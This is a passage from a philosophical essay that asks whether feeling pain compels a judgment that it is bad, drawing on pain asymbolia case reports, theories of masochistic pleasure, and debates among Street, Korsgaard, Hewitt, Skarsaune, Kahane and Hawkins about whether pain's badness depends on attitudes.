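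Grahek thought that ordinary pain has a sensory part, which includes its location and intensity, and an emotional part, which makes it unpleasant and moves the person to act. He thought that only the sensory part remains in asymbolia, and he called it a "blunt, fleshless, inert sensation". On this reading, asymbolia doesn't show that someone can feel negative valence without judging it bad, because the patients' pain no longer has negative valence.

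If Grahek is right that pain can occur without being unpleasant, a mind could feel pain, think clearly and correctly judge that the pain was not bad. So anyone who thinks that the feeling forces a judgment should limit the claim to unpleasant pain, or make it about unpleasantness in general. Many philosophers have thought this qualification unnecessary because every pain they can imagine is unpleasant, but Grahek did not trust this kind of reasoning. Even if all of a person's own pains have been unpleasant, it does not follow that all pains must be.

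The case for two separable parts would be stronger if the unpleasantness could also occur without the sensation. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999) first reported the usual example, a stroke patient who had an unpleasant feeling he could not describe. Duval and Klein say that to many readers he seems to have felt ordinary pain without being able to tell where it was. Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020) described four people with epilepsy who were fully alert during seizures and behaved as if in pain, but did not report any pain sensation. Their behaviour suggests that the unpleasantness can occur without the sensation, although they could have behaved that way without feeling anything unpleasant.

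### Not caring about the body

Grahek's account explains why the patients leave their hands in hot water. But Bain (2014) points out in *Pains that Don't Hurt* that much of their behaviour has nothing to do with pain. Some of Schilder and Stengel's patients put their fingers into flames, and one jammed objects into her eyelids. Patients did not react when examiners came at them with hammers, knives and needles. One man recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did not get out of the way, and it almost ran him over. People born unable to feel pain still try to avoid injury, so a loss of unpleasantness would not explain why someone ignores a lorry.

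In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. He writes that they are indifferent to cuts and burns because "they can no longer conceive of why such events are bad". As an imperativist, Klein thinks that pain itself is a command to protect part of the body. On his view, the patients still receive the command but do not accept its authority. Griffith and Kind explain this with Klein's own comparison to someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and does not realise that the policeman is talking to them.

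Bain compares Grahek's and Klein's accounts of asymbolia to a burglar alarm. On Grahek's account, the system detects an intruder but no alarm sounds, while on Klein's, the alarm sounds but nobody responds. If the alarm is the unpleasantness, then the patients Klein describes have pain as unpleasant as anyone's and do not mind it, which makes them real versions of Coolman. Bain understood Klein's early account this way, and reports that Klein agreed in correspondence that it did not explain asymbolia by a change in how unpleasant the pain was.

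Klein's later statements are harder to interpret. In *Pain vs Suffering*, a blog post about his book *What the Body Commands*, he separates pain from suffering, the feeling that makes a person want to be rid of the pain. He thinks very mild pains can occur without suffering. An ache from sitting too long, for example, may make someone shift in their chair without being bad to feel. When a reader asked about asymbolia, Klein replied that the patients feel pain but are not moved by its command, and added that they are "unmoved by suffering too". This might mean that they suffer but do not care, or that they do not suffer. Bain (2017), in his *Review of Klein, Colin. What the Body Commands*, assumes that the patients' pains are not unpleasant and asks whether Klein can explain why.

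If Klein means that the patients suffer and do not care, someone who holds that pain forces any mind to judge it bad could reply that these patients, like newborns, lack a capacity the judgment requires and so are not counterexamples. But on Klein's account, the patients have lost the ability to see why *damage* is bad. A person could fail to see why a cut on the hand matters and still see why agony matters. The reply works only if losing the first ability means losing the second, and Klein's account does not establish that.

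Bain's main argument against the view that asymbolic patients still find pain unpleasant uses allodynia, a condition in which even a harmless touch can cause agony. People with allodynia pull away from touches they know will not injure them, so they are not pulling away to protect their bodies. An asymbolic patient who did not care about her body should therefore still pull away from a pinprick if it felt unpleasant. She does not pull away, so Bain concludes that the pinprick does not feel unpleasant to her.

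Someone could respond that the brain damage also removed the patients' ordinary desire to be free of unpleasant feelings. Bain rejects this because the patients talk as if their pain were not unpleasant, and because unpleasant experiences seem to move people without any further desire. The second reason can't help settle whether pain forces a judgment, because that dispute is partly about whether a mind could have an unpleasant experience and be wholly indifferent to it. So the case against this response rests mainly on what the patients say.

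### Bain's combined account

Bain agrees with Klein that asymbolic patients no longer care about their bodies and with Grahek that their pain is no longer unpleasant, and he thinks the loss of care explains the loss of unpleasantness. According to his evaluativism, a pain is unpleasant only if the damage seems bad to the person feeling it, and he argues that damage can seem bad in this way only to someone who cares about the thing damaged. If two people watch a rock fall towards a vase and only one of them cares about the vase, only that person will be afraid. An asymbolic patient feels that something has damaged her hand, but since she does not care about her body, the damage does not seem bad to her and the pain is not unpleasant.

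Bain's account covers both the pinpricks and the lorry. It also implies that asymbolia is not a case of unpleasant pain without a judgment of badness. It partly fits the view that feeling pain forces us to judge it bad, since the unpleasantness and the impression that something is bad disappear together. But that impression is about the state of the hand, and the account does not imply that anyone who feels an unpleasant pain must judge *the pain* bad. Bain calls his conclusions tentative and admits that the case studies are old, few and inconsistent.

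Thirst is one difficulty for Bain's account. Schilder and Stengel's patient felt thirsty and drank. If thirst, like pain, is unpleasant because a state of the body seems bad, it should not have moved a patient who no longer cared about her body. Bain suggests that she might have stopped caring whether her body was damaged but still cared whether its needs were met. That would resolve the difficulty, but he offers it as one possibility among several.

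The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont raised a different difficulty for the view that pain's unpleasantness depends on caring about the damaged part of the body. Bain describes her example in *When Pain Isn't Painful*. People with somatoparaphrenia feel that one of their limbs is not their own. They may be disgusted by the limb, stay calm when someone threatens it, and sometimes injure it themselves. Yet some of them feel unpleasant pain in it. If the view were right, they should be asymbolic in that limb, feeling pain there without finding it unpleasant.

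In *Pain, care, and the body*, Klein replies that such counterexamples are weak and that the link between pain and care holds when properly understood. Disgust with one's body does seem a poor sign of indifference to it, since, as Bain points out, people can hate how their bodies look and still care about them. Calm is harder to dismiss, because calm in the face of threats is part of the evidence that people with pain asymbolia do not care about their bodies.

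If de Vignemont is right, her cases show that a person can feel unpleasant pain in a limb they do not care about. That person may still mind the pain as much as anyone would, so the cases do not count against the claim that feeling pain forces a mind to judge it bad.

### Pain that seems to be someone else's

In *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*, Gerrans compares asymbolia to depersonalization, in which people feel detached from themselves or their experiences. He thinks the brain normally treats signs of bodily damage as distressing almost automatically, because it represents the damage as affecting the self and its prospects. In asymbolia, the person still feels the damage, but it does not seem to matter to them.

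Klein and Duval have collected similar reports from early French psychiatry. In 1907 Paul Sollier described a woman who said that when someone pricked her, it seemed to be happening to another person. The psychologist Pierre Janet quoted a patient who agreed that a pinch was pain of a kind but said that it was "not real pain" and that "I do not suffer". Another of Janet's patients said that it was painful and that the arm felt like withdrawing, but called it "a pain that did not reach the soul" and added, "I do not know whether I am suffering".

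It is not obvious whether the unpleasantness survives on this reading. Griffith and Kind take Gerrans to hold that the patients have lost the ability to care about the painfulness of pain, which suggests that the painfulness is still there. But if the distress comes from representing the damage as something that matters to the self, as Gerrans proposes, it should disappear when patients no longer represent the damage that way, and they would again have no negative valence to judge.

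Suppose instead that the pain stays unpleasant but seems to the patient to belong to someone else. If she were calm about it, she would be feeling something unpleasant without judging "this is bad for me", but only because she was mistaken about whose pain it was. This would not be a case of someone recognizing a pain as her own and finding nothing bad in it.

Depersonalization is much more common than asymbolia. Duval and Klein cite an estimate that as many as 70 percent of people have at least one episode. If the two conditions are related, researchers have many more people they can question. But the two conditions differ. Depersonalized patients often behave normally and complain that their feelings have gone. In one case from 1905, a woman was very distressed that she no longer felt anything for her husband or child. The asymbolic patients in Berthier's study, by contrast, behaved very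 abnormally and did not complain, and some were remarkably cheerful.

### Whether it is pain at all

Griffith and Kind deny that the reports show the patients felt pain. Many of the patients had trouble understanding speech, which makes their answers hard to interpret. Five of the ten patients Schilder and Stengel studied in 1931 recovered from asymbolia as their language problems cleared up. Two patients said they remembered someone inflicting the pain but had not felt it. Some of the patients Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman described in 1948 insisted that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Griffith and Kind conclude that "asymbolia" is probably a symptom of several disorders, and that philosophers should stop using it as evidence about pain until there is better data.

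They also argue that Grahek contradicts himself. He thinks that pain is essentially made up of several parts and that asymbolic patients have only one of them, yet he still calls what they have pain, which is like calling a wheel a bicycle. Duval and Klein answer that "pain" may work like the name of a species. Humans typically have kidneys, but someone who has lost both and lives on dialysis is still human. Similarly, pain may typically be unpleasant, but an experience that isn't unpleasant could still be pain.

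Duval and Klein accept that the condition is rare and that the reports are ambiguous, but think Griffith and Kind expect too much of the reports. Brain damage seldom affects only one function, and the insula is near areas important for language, so it is not surprising that patients often have a language disorder too. Some patients have no language disorder and still call what they feel pain. Patients who never call it pain may have been misdiagnosed. Duval and Klein also think patients whose pain has changed so much might well be confused about what to call it.

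Their defence of the diagnosis is reasonable, but the dispute matters less here than for a theory of pain. If Griffith and Kind are right, the patients feel no pain and have nothing to judge. If Grahek or Bain is right, they feel pain that is not unpleasant. In either case, the patients are not a counterexample to the claim about judgment. Griffith and Kind's doubts about the testimony also apply to using it to show that the pain *is* unpleasant and the patients do not mind.

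### Do the patients say that it feels bad?

The best evidence that the pain still feels unpleasant to these patients is that they say it "hurts". In a passage that Griffith and Kind quote, one of Schilder and Stengel's patients smiled and said "oh hurts, that hurts", jerked the palm slightly, and then stretched the hand towards the examiner. Another patient, whom Stengel studied with Otto Pötzl in 1937, said "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me; that is nothing". If "hurts" means "feels unpleasant", these people felt something unpleasant and did not mind it.

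Klein, following the philosopher R. M. Hare, points out that "pain" can mean a sensation, the unpleasantness that usually comes with it, or both. "Hurts" seems to be ambiguous in much the same way. A person who has only ever had unpleasant pains has never needed separate words for the sensation and the unpleasantness. If brain damage removed the unpleasantness and left the sensation, it would be natural for that person to say "it hurts, but it doesn't bother me."

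Translation further weakens the evidence. Griffith and Kind give one patient's answer as "It hurts indeed", which sounds emphatic. The German was "Es tut schon weh", and Duval and Klein think that "schon" suggests mild surprise. The patient said this in reply to the examiner, who had just asked whether the prick on her left hand had hurt. She then said that she did not know what it really was and, touching her chest, that perhaps it was her heart.

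There are other signs that some unpleasantness may remain. One of Stengel's patients grimaced, and another said he was "used to" pain after a lifetime of manual work, as if he were merely tough. Bain notes that heart rate and sweating also responded normally in Berthier's patients. But both can also increase during exercise, without anything unpleasant happening. Toughness does not explain why most of the patients did not wince, or why they ignored threats to their bodies. According to Bain, Berthier's patients reported no unpleasantness.

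Griffith and Kind mention a compromise by Thomas Park, who thinks the patients' pain is still unpleasant, but far less so than normal. This fits the remark "it hurts a bit" rather well. It would also make the patients like ordinary people, who often call a slight pain "nothing" when they mean it isn't worth fussing over. Someone can say this and still agree that the pain is pro tanto bad.

The electric shocks suggest the same thing. According to Griffith and Kind, the three patients eventually found the shocks intolerable, but only at strengths far beyond what healthy people would accept. Perhaps a very strong shock was unpleasant even for them, and they then objected to it as anyone else would. The philosopher Richard Gray suggests that the shocks may have become too intense, whether or not they were painful. The experimenters could have helped to settle this by asking the patients whether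 a shock felt unpleasant, separately from whether it hurt, and whether they would mind if it continued for hours.

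## Pain that is liked or sought

Patients with pain asymbolia seem not to mind pain. Some healthy people even seek pain out and say they like it. If one of them felt the full unpleasantness of a pain, wanted it for its own sake and was thinking clearly, that person might well judge it good. That judgment would count against the claim that feeling pain forces any mind to judge it bad.

In *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure*, Klein (2014) calls a pleasure masochistic if someone finds an experience both pleasant and painful, and finds it pleasant because of the pain. He thinks most people have felt such pleasure at least occasionally. His examples include wiggling a loose tooth, eating very hot chillies, running marathons, getting tattoos, being whipped (for sex or not), brooding on a grievance and watching gory films. He prefers to talk about these pleasures rather than about masochists,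 because even self-described sexual masochists usually like only very specific pains in very specific circumstances.

Not everyone who chooses pain likes it, though, and Klein admits that some of the activities on his list need a different explanation.

### Pain as the price of something else

According to the Roman historian Livy, Mucius Scaevola thrust his hand into a flame to intimidate the Etruscans. Klein assumes that Scaevola wanted glory and put up with the pain to get it. The burning was unpleasant, and the demonstration worked because he was willing to do something so awful. Klein suspects that some people at the gym or in a tattoo parlour also put up with pain only for the result.

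R. M. Hare describes in *Pain and evil* (1964) how a person may dislike a pain in itself but accept it willingly as a necessary condition of something else, such as sexual satisfaction or the purgation of sin. Others had suggested that masochists do this. Hare was not sure, and left masochists out of his discussion.

People who accept pain for a reward still seem to weigh the pain against the reward. Hewitt, who now publishes as Rawlette, summarises experiments in which Michel Cabanac asked people to rate the pleasure or displeasure of two stimuli in various combinations, such as sweetness with sourness, or temperature with fatigue. When he then let them adjust one of the two, they tended to move to the combination with the highest total rating, counting displeasure as negative. Cabanac found the same pattern when people weighed physical pain against money. People who thought pain was pro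 tanto bad would behave this way, but the choices alone can't show whether they judged it bad or were only moved to avoid it.

Sometimes pain itself causes pleasure. Painful activities can release endorphins, which make people mildly euphoric, and Klein thinks arousal can also carry over from one feeling to another. He cites a study by the psychologists Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron, in which people crossing a high, rickety bridge were more likely to show signs of attraction to a female experimenter than people crossing a low, stable one. One explanation is that some of their fear turned into attraction. Klein suggests that something similar explains some of the apparent masochism in ordinary sex. The study was about fear, so applying it to pain is a guess. But if Klein is right, the pleasure in these cases is a separate feeling that the pain helped to produce.

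The psychologists Siri Leknes and Brock Bastian propose that we stop thinking of pain as simply unpleasant. They list among its benefits redemption after a wrong, a chance to show bravery, and relief, since ordinary experiences can seem pleasant just after a pain has ended. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* objects that pain has these benefits only because it is unpleasant. This seems right about all three. People would not have admired Scaevola for holding his hand in a fire if it had not been unpleasant, and relief is pleasant because something unpleasant has ended.

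One way to identify these cases is to ask whether the person would take the benefit without the pain. People who merely endure or use pain usually would. But Klein often eats hot chillies alone, just because he likes the burn, and a chilli without it would be no use to him. He also points out that some people pay sex workers to whip them, which costs more than sex.

Marathon runners are harder to classify, because pain is an unavoidable part of the race and a runner may enjoy the race as a whole. Klein replies that enjoying the whole isn't enough for a masochistic pleasure. He might enjoy a film at a shabby arthouse cinema and want the uncomfortable seats to stay because they are part of its charm, without enjoying the discomfort. The philosopher Fred Feldman suggests that masochists are pleased by the fact that they are in pain. Klein thinks this is also too broad. A patient who wakes from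 surgery with pain in her leg might be delighted that it hurts, because the alternative was amputation, without taking any pleasure in the pain itself.

None of these people disagrees with the claim about judgment. Each can say that the pain was bad but that something else made it worthwhile.

### Pain that has stopped being unpleasant

Other people feel pain and don't mind it. In a passage that Klein quotes, Hare says that most people could draw the point of a needle gently across their skin and truthfully report a pain that they did not dislike. Some might prefer not to feel it, but most people would also prefer not to feel giddy, although children often make themselves giddy out of interest. Yet nobody thinks it is nonsense to say "I feel giddy, but do not dislike it." Hare wanted to know whether someone could give a pain their full attention and still not dislike it, so he set aside people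 who are too busy to notice their pain, such as a footballer injured during a game. He thought he had done this himself with a pain he had felt.

Unpleasantness can also disappear with habit. Hewitt observes that people often dislike a new food and later come to like it. She thinks the sweetness, saltiness, texture and smell can stay the same while a pleasant feeling replaces the disgust. A child who hates chillies and grows up to love them may have changed in the same way.

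If that is what happened, the adult's enjoyment of chillies shows only that someone can feel the burn without finding it unpleasant. The same goes for Hare's needle. Someone who has a pain that isn't unpleasant and sees nothing bad in it may be right.

Perhaps masochism works this way too. In the right setting, a whipping might stop being unpleasant and leave a sensation that the person enjoys. Mitchell (2022), in *Liking That It Hurts*, disagrees. He thinks a masochist asked why he liked the pain would say "I like that it hurts", and if it did not hurt, he might ask for more until it did. Mitchell adds that a sadist would get no joy from inflicting pain on someone with asymbolia.

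Mitchell's conversation is imaginary, and "hurts" is as ambiguous in it as it was in the remarks of asymbolic patients. A masochist might use the word for a very intense sensation that he finds wholly pleasant. But people who describe these experiences tend to talk about how much they can bear, and nobody needs to bear a sensation that is wholly pleasant.

### At the edge of what a person can bear

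Klein bases his own theory on reports of this kind. A child with a loose tooth keeps pushing it until the pain is almost too much, backs off, and then tries again. Chilli lovers want food that is nearly too hot, not merely spicy. Klein thinks it is no accident that reports of pleasure in pain come from marathon runners rather than casual basketball players. Sexual masochists talk about finding their "edge", and a popular manual advises beginners to aim for a pain that makes them gasp but not withdraw.

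He concludes that masochistic pleasure is pleasure in a pain that is almost, but not quite, unbearable. He calls this the penumbral theory, after the shadowy border where such pains lie. On his account, the experience has three layers:

1. There is a bodily sensation, such as the sting of a slap.
2. The sensation feels painful. Klein uses "painfulness" for a felt quality that bodily pains have in common with grief, extreme hunger and lights that are too bright, so it is close to what other authors call unpleasantness.
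3. The painfulness itself feels pleasant, because it is so close to the limit.

Being near the limit isn't always pleasant. Someone might go round a grim historical museum, taking in only as much horror as they can stand, and hate every minute. Klein therefore offers several reasons why people sometimes enjoy it. The feeling may be new, as it is for a child with a loose tooth. A runner may value the self-control it takes to stay near the limit. With a lover, it can be a sign of trust, because the other person could push too far and doesn't. Someone who keeps replaying a painful memory may enjoy discovering that they can bear it. Klein insists that these reasons explain why the painfulness is pleasant, and that the person isn't enjoying the reasons themselves. Similarly, he likes his statue of a camel partly because of its defiant pose, but the thing he likes is the statue, not the reason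 for liking it.

Klein argues that an experience can be pleasant and painful at once, which many philosophers have assumed is impossible. The pain pushes the person away while the pleasure pulls them back, just as a single physical object can be both pushed and pulled. These different causal roles depend on different features of the experience. It is painful simply because it is a pain, but its exact severity is what makes it pleasant.

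The theory explains why masochistic pleasures are uncommon, and why the same person can enjoy a spanking and hate a headache. Klein's evidence is mostly people's own accounts of themselves, and he has chosen examples that fit. A gentle press on a bruise, or a cold swim on a hot day, may not be close to the limit of what someone can bear.

If Klein is right, masochistic pleasure is a much weaker counterexample than it looks, because the pleasure depends on the pain being hard to bear. A person who enjoys the pain must therefore be aware of something that counts against it. Someone who saw nothing against the pain would have nothing to control and no need to trust anybody. The runner can consistently say that the ache is awful, that its awfulness is a bad thing about it, and that she loves being able to stand it.

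### Masochism and the desire view

Mitchell argues that masochists refute the desire view of unpleasantness, which holds that an experience is unpleasant only if its subject wants it to stop for its own sake. At least some masochists want an unpleasant experience to continue. It must be unpleasant for them in much the same way as it is for everyone else, or it would not be what they are looking for. Yet the desire view implies that it is not unpleasant, because they do not want it to stop.

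The argument assumes that a masochist has no desire for the pain to stop. But people can want something both to continue and to end. Klein thinks that a man who is enjoying a whipping still has some motivation to protect himself but doesn't act on it. A desire theorist could say that the man wants one aspect of the experience to stop, which makes it unpleasant, and another to continue, which makes it pleasant.

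Mitchell has two objections to this proposal. He doubts that a pain, or even part of one, could be pleasant. He also thinks the proposal treats masochism as an everyday conflict of desires, and therefore as perfectly rational, when it seems perverse. The second objection will not persuade anyone who, like Klein, thinks that masochistic pleasures are common and need not be a sign of anything wrong. The current American psychiatric manual does not treat unusual sexual interests as a disorder unless they distress the person or involve something morally and legally problematic.

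Mitchell considers another reply more promising. The masochist may want the pain to stop for its own sake but want it to continue as a means to something else, such as pleasing the person who inflicts it. Mitchell objects that this would make the masochist too much like a man in the dentist's chair when the drill hits a nerve. The man is in agony and wants the pain to stop for its own sake, but he puts up with it for the sake of his teeth, and he certainly does not like that it hurts.

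A desire theorist could also say that masochists want, for its own sake, to desire that the pain stop. On this account, a masochist likes disliking the pain rather than liking the pain itself. Mitchell finds this too intellectual for something as bodily as masochism. He does not claim to have settled the matter, but he thinks the desire view has a problem until someone explains these cases better.

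If Mitchell is right that some people want an unpleasant experience for its own sake and are drawn to its unpleasantness, that is evidence against the idea that unpleasantness always moves people to avoid it. It is weaker evidence that these people don't judge the experience bad, because people often want things they think are bad, and the masochist Mitchell describes may do the same. If part of the appeal is that the experience is perverse, he presumably knows that it is the kind of thing most people have good reason to avoid.

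### Street's Pain Dilemma

If some people like even unpleasant pain, then pain may be bad only for those who dislike it. In that case, a mind that felt a burn without disliking it would have nothing to judge bad. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that the badness of pain does depend on attitudes. Her opponents are realists who think that some things are good or bad independently of *all* our evaluative attitudes. She counts desires and unreflective feelings as evaluative attitudes, along with judgments.

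Street's main argument starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. A realist who thinks this influence had nothing to do with the truth about value must accept that most of our value judgments are probably wrong. If the realist instead thinks that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truth, this is a poor scientific explanation, because certain judgments would have helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not they were true.

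A realist might answer that pain is an exception. On this view, evolution made injuries painful and pain is bad by its very nature, so it is no mystery how we came to be right about it. Street responds with the Pain Dilemma. She focuses on what she considers the hardest case for her view, the claim that someone's pain gives *that person* a reason to avoid, lessen or stop it.

The dilemma is about the proposal that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it to count in favour of doing whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. A bear could meet this condition without much thought, by feeling an urge to get away. The condition does not make the attitude part of the pain. Similarly, "Juliet's beloved" refers to Romeo, not to Romeo plus Juliet's love, though he would not be her beloved without that love.

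Street's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Either a sensation has to meet this condition to be a pain, or it does not.
2. If it does not, someone could feel pain and unreflectively welcome it.
3. It is implausible that a pain someone welcomes is in itself a reason for them to stop it.
4. A realist who insists that it is must explain why nearly everyone dislikes the very sensations that are supposed to be bad. Natural selection explains this without mentioning their badness.
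5. If a sensation does have to meet the condition, then pain is bad at least partly because of an evaluative attitude towards it.
6. So either way, pain is not bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes.

Street supports the third premise with the example of a patient with a broken leg. Medication has stopped the pain from bothering him at all, and a new drug then makes him enjoy it. A realist who rejects the condition would have to tell him that the sensation still gives him a reason to get rid of it, and that he is wrong to think otherwise. Street thinks the patient could correctly reason that losing a sensation he enjoys is a small point against letting the leg heal, but that he should let it heal anyway because he needs to walk.

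The example is persuasive, but the patient isn't enjoying something unpleasant. The earlier medication removed whatever bothered him about the sensation before he took the miracle drug. A realist who thinks that *unpleasantness* is bad can therefore agree with everything Street says about him. She has shown that a bodily sensation need not be bad if the person feeling it doesn't mind it, and few people who know of morphine's effects would deny that.

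For the fourth premise, she asks us to imagine a creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking and its tissues tearing. It would leave few descendants, and animals that hated these sensations would do better whether or not the sensations were really bad. This explains well why we dislike how injuries feel. It also makes almost universal dislike poor evidence that the sensations are bad, though it doesn't show that they aren't. Almost universal *judgments* that pain is bad are also poor evidence if people make them because they dislike pain.

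### Pain as the perception of a reason

Christine Korsgaard also denies that pain is a reason to do anything. In her Cambridge lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) says that someone who reports being in pain is announcing a strong impulse to change their condition, not describing a condition that gives them a reason to change it. On her view, pain is painful because we are inclined to fight the sensation.

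She writes, "Pain wouldn't hurt if you could just relax and enjoy it." Her evidence is that lying down or taking a tranquillizer helps. She argues that this would be hard to explain if the painfulness were in the sensations, since lying down does not change them.

Korsgaard calls pain our *perception* that we have a reason to change our condition. On this view, the pain of a burned hand makes the person aware of a reason to do something about the hand, but is not itself a reason. This comes close to supporting the claim that pain forces a judgment of badness, because nobody could be in pain without seeming to perceive a reason to act. But, as on Bain's account, a person could decline to believe that there is such a reason, or could believe it, treat the burn, and still deny that the pain was bad.

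Korsgaard's argument about lying down depends on what she means by "the sensations". If she means the searing in the palm, she may well be right that it stays the same. But relaxing might change how unpleasant the experience is, and unpleasantness may be a feeling too.

### Whether dislike is itself a feeling

Hewitt thinks Street and Korsgaard both divide the experience of pain into a sensation and a reaction to it, notice that the sensation alone isn't bad, and conclude that the badness depends on the reaction. She objects that they do not consider that the reaction may include a further felt quality, which she identifies with badness itself. If it does, the badness of pain depends on that quality and not on any attitude towards it.

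The philosopher Austen Clark thinks the reaction is only a disposition. In his view, the same sensation can be more or less painful depending on the person's preferences, so painfulness can't be a felt quality. Hewitt replies that an aversion might have a feeling of its own. She asks us to imagine a woman who smiles, sighs and asks for more whenever someone pricks her with a pin, but who is secretly in great pain and can't control her behaviour. We can imagine being her, which suggests that a felt aversion differs from a tendency to avoid something.

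She also offers real cases. People whose spinal cords no longer carry signals to the brain may pull back a leg from something harmful without reporting any pain. In another, a woman smiled and laughed when the researcher C. W. Sem-Jacobsen stimulated a supposed "pleasure region" in her brain, but one day she became angry and said she did not enjoy the stimulations at all. Her case is weaker evidence than the reflexes, because she may have enjoyed the stimulations at first and then grown tired of them. But it is a reason not to rely on smiles as evidence of enjoyment, including the smiles of people who say they like pain.

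Hewitt's only claim about masochists is that they arguably feel pleasure, or relief from psychological suffering, along with the pain or when they expect the pain to end. If so, their experience could include both something good and something bad.

It is unclear how much of this Street needs to deny. Her description of an unreflective attitude includes feeling distress at a sensation and relief when it subsides. She could accept that the distress is a feeling and still call it an evaluative attitude. She and Hewitt would then agree that pain is bad because of how whoever feels it reacts, but disagree about whether its badness therefore depends on an attitude.

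Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, thinks the whole dilemma rests on an ambiguity of this kind. He finds four different mental states in Street's talk of taking a sensation to count in favour of stopping it:

- disliking the sensation, or feeling distress at it;
- feeling a push to get rid of it;
- believing, or something like believing, that there is a reason to get rid of it;
- believing, or something like believing, that it is bad.

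Animals that lack concepts can be in pain, so a sensation can be painful without either of the beliefs. Pain much more plausibly requires dislike, and perhaps a push. But Skarsaune argues that realists never claimed that badness is independent of these. He quotes a manuscript in which Derek Parfit says that a sensation is pleasant, painful or unpleasant because we like or dislike it. Thomas Nagel, another realist, describes pain as a sensation towards which we feel involuntary desire or aversion, and still treats its badness as a central example of an objective fact about value. Skarsaune knows of no realist who holds the view Street may be arguing against, that the badness of pain has nothing to do with how pain affects us.

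Skarsaune proposes that realism about pain is the view that anyone in pain who judges "this pain isn't bad" is mistaken, except perhaps in a few unusual cases. The Pain Dilemma does not threaten this view, because the person's dislike may make the pain bad whatever they conclude about it. On this view, someone could intensely dislike a burn and still wrongly judge it neutral, and he does not say that feeling the burn would prevent this mistake.

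Skarsaune answers the evolutionary argument by saying that natural selection did not have to give our ancestors an ability to detect what was already good or bad. It made them enjoy things like food and suffer from things like injury. If suffering is bad for whoever suffers, evolution made injuries bad for us when it made us dislike them, so it is no coincidence that we think they are bad. If suffering usually isn't bad, a great many of our beliefs about value are false, but that would be true on any theory. This is a fair defence of people who already think that pain is bad. As Skarsaune says, though, his conclusions are conditional, so they give no reason to believe pain is bad to someone who doesn't already believe it.

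### Bad unless someone likes it

Philosophers who accept that someone can feel pain without disliking it, and that such pain isn't intrinsically bad, often conclude that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that someone can accept both claims and still hold that pain is bad because of what it feels like.

A condition for something's being bad need not be what makes it bad. A match won't light without oxygen, but when someone asks why it lit, we usually mention the striking. In the same way, pain might be bad only when people dislike it, but bad because of how it then feels. Hare's needle and Street's patient are therefore compatible with the view that the badness lies in the feeling.

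In *Subjectivists Should Say*, Hawkins argues that an unpleasant sensation is bad for someone because of how it feels, unless they like, enjoy or value it. She begins with newborns, who may be too young to have the kind of attitudes that could make something bad. She thinks it would be bizarre to deny that their pain is bad for them, so she concludes that it must be bad simply because it is unpleasant.

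Adults complicate this because they sometimes enjoy experiences that hurt, such as jumping into a freezing lake or having a deep-tissue massage. The philosopher Gwen Bradford calls these experiences "hurts so good", and Hawkins borrows the label. Both think that in some of these cases people enjoy the unpleasantness itself, and that it is then not bad at all, rather than slightly bad but outweighed by the enjoyment.

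Bradford describes an hour-long massage that hurts more and more, but the client enjoys it just as much at the end as at the beginning. Bradford thinks the value of the massage stays the same because her enjoyment does. If the hurting were bad and the enjoyment merely outweighed it, the massage would get steadily worse for her.

This is a harder case for realists than Street's patient, because the client's muscles still ache unpleasantly and she enjoys the ache. Hewitt would presumably have to say that the ache does make the massage slightly worse. She could cite Cabanac's experiments, in which people seemed to subtract displeasure from pleasure when choosing between combinations of stimuli. But his subjects were trading one stimulus against another, whereas the client enjoys the unpleasantness itself. It might help to offer her another hour with the same enjoyment and less pain. If she saw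 no advantage in it, that would support Bradford. If she preferred it, the pain probably did make the massage worse.

Bradford says only that enjoying a pain defeats its badness. Hawkins thinks it makes the whole experience good, because she accepts the principle that something can't be bad for you if you have the right kind of positive attitude towards it. She argues that theories on which value never depends on attitudes can't easily accommodate this. Such theories normally explain our dislike of pain as an appropriate response to something bad, so they would imply that someone who enjoys pain is responding wrongly. But if enjoyed pain isn't bad, there is nothing wrong with enjoying it, and these theories have to explain how liking and disliking the same kind of feeling could both be appropriate.

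Hawkins's principle implies that if someone enjoyed hours of agony, the agony would not be bad for them. According to Hawkins, Kahane finds this counterintuitive and treats it as an excellent reason to reject the view that pain is bad because people dislike it. Hawkins finds it hard to imagine any actual human with such an attitude. She also doubts that anyone could justify a line between mild pains, which enjoyment makes harmless, and severe ones, which it doesn't, since it would be odd if a certain amount of enjoyed pain were good but a tiny bit more were suddenly bad.

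Hawkins writes for people who already agree that pain is at least sometimes bad, and says her paper will hold little interest for anyone else. But if she is right, a massage client who attends closely to the ache, enjoys it, and judges that it isn't bad for her is making no mistake. Unpleasantness would therefore not always force a clear-thinking mind to judge it bad. At most, it would force that judgment on people who do not like it.

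This restriction still leaves something to argue about. Coolman, who is in intense pain and merely has no desire for it to stop, does not enjoy it. By Hawkins's formula his pain is bad for him, and he would be wrong to deny it. (She does not apply the formula quite consistently, because she also mentions people who are indifferent to an ordinary pain among those for whom it intuitively isn't bad.)

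### Enjoying a pain and judging it

The massage client is a counterexample only if she thinks the hurting is not bad in any respect. "I like that it hurts" doesn't settle this, because it expresses an attitude rather than a judgment. People enjoy gossip that they think is cruel and cigarettes that they think are killing them. Someone could equally enjoy an ache and think that, as far as it goes, it is bad to be aching.

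Many people would be puzzled if someone sympathised with them about the burn of a good curry. A defender of the view that feeling pain forces any mind to judge it bad could suggest that these people are thinking of the meal as a whole, or that the burn stopped being unpleasant to them long ago. These explanations are probably correct for some people. But to apply them to everyone, the defender would need evidence that nobody enjoys the unpleasantness itself, and Klein, Mitchell, Bradford and Hawkins all think some people do.

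The defender could instead insist that the client is mistaken, as Hewitt's theory seems to imply. The defender would then have to give up the version of the claim that says such a dissenter is inconceivable, and would still have to explain what mistake she has made. She has not forgotten what the ache is like, because she is feeling it now. She has not contradicted herself either, unless "unpleasant" already means "bad".

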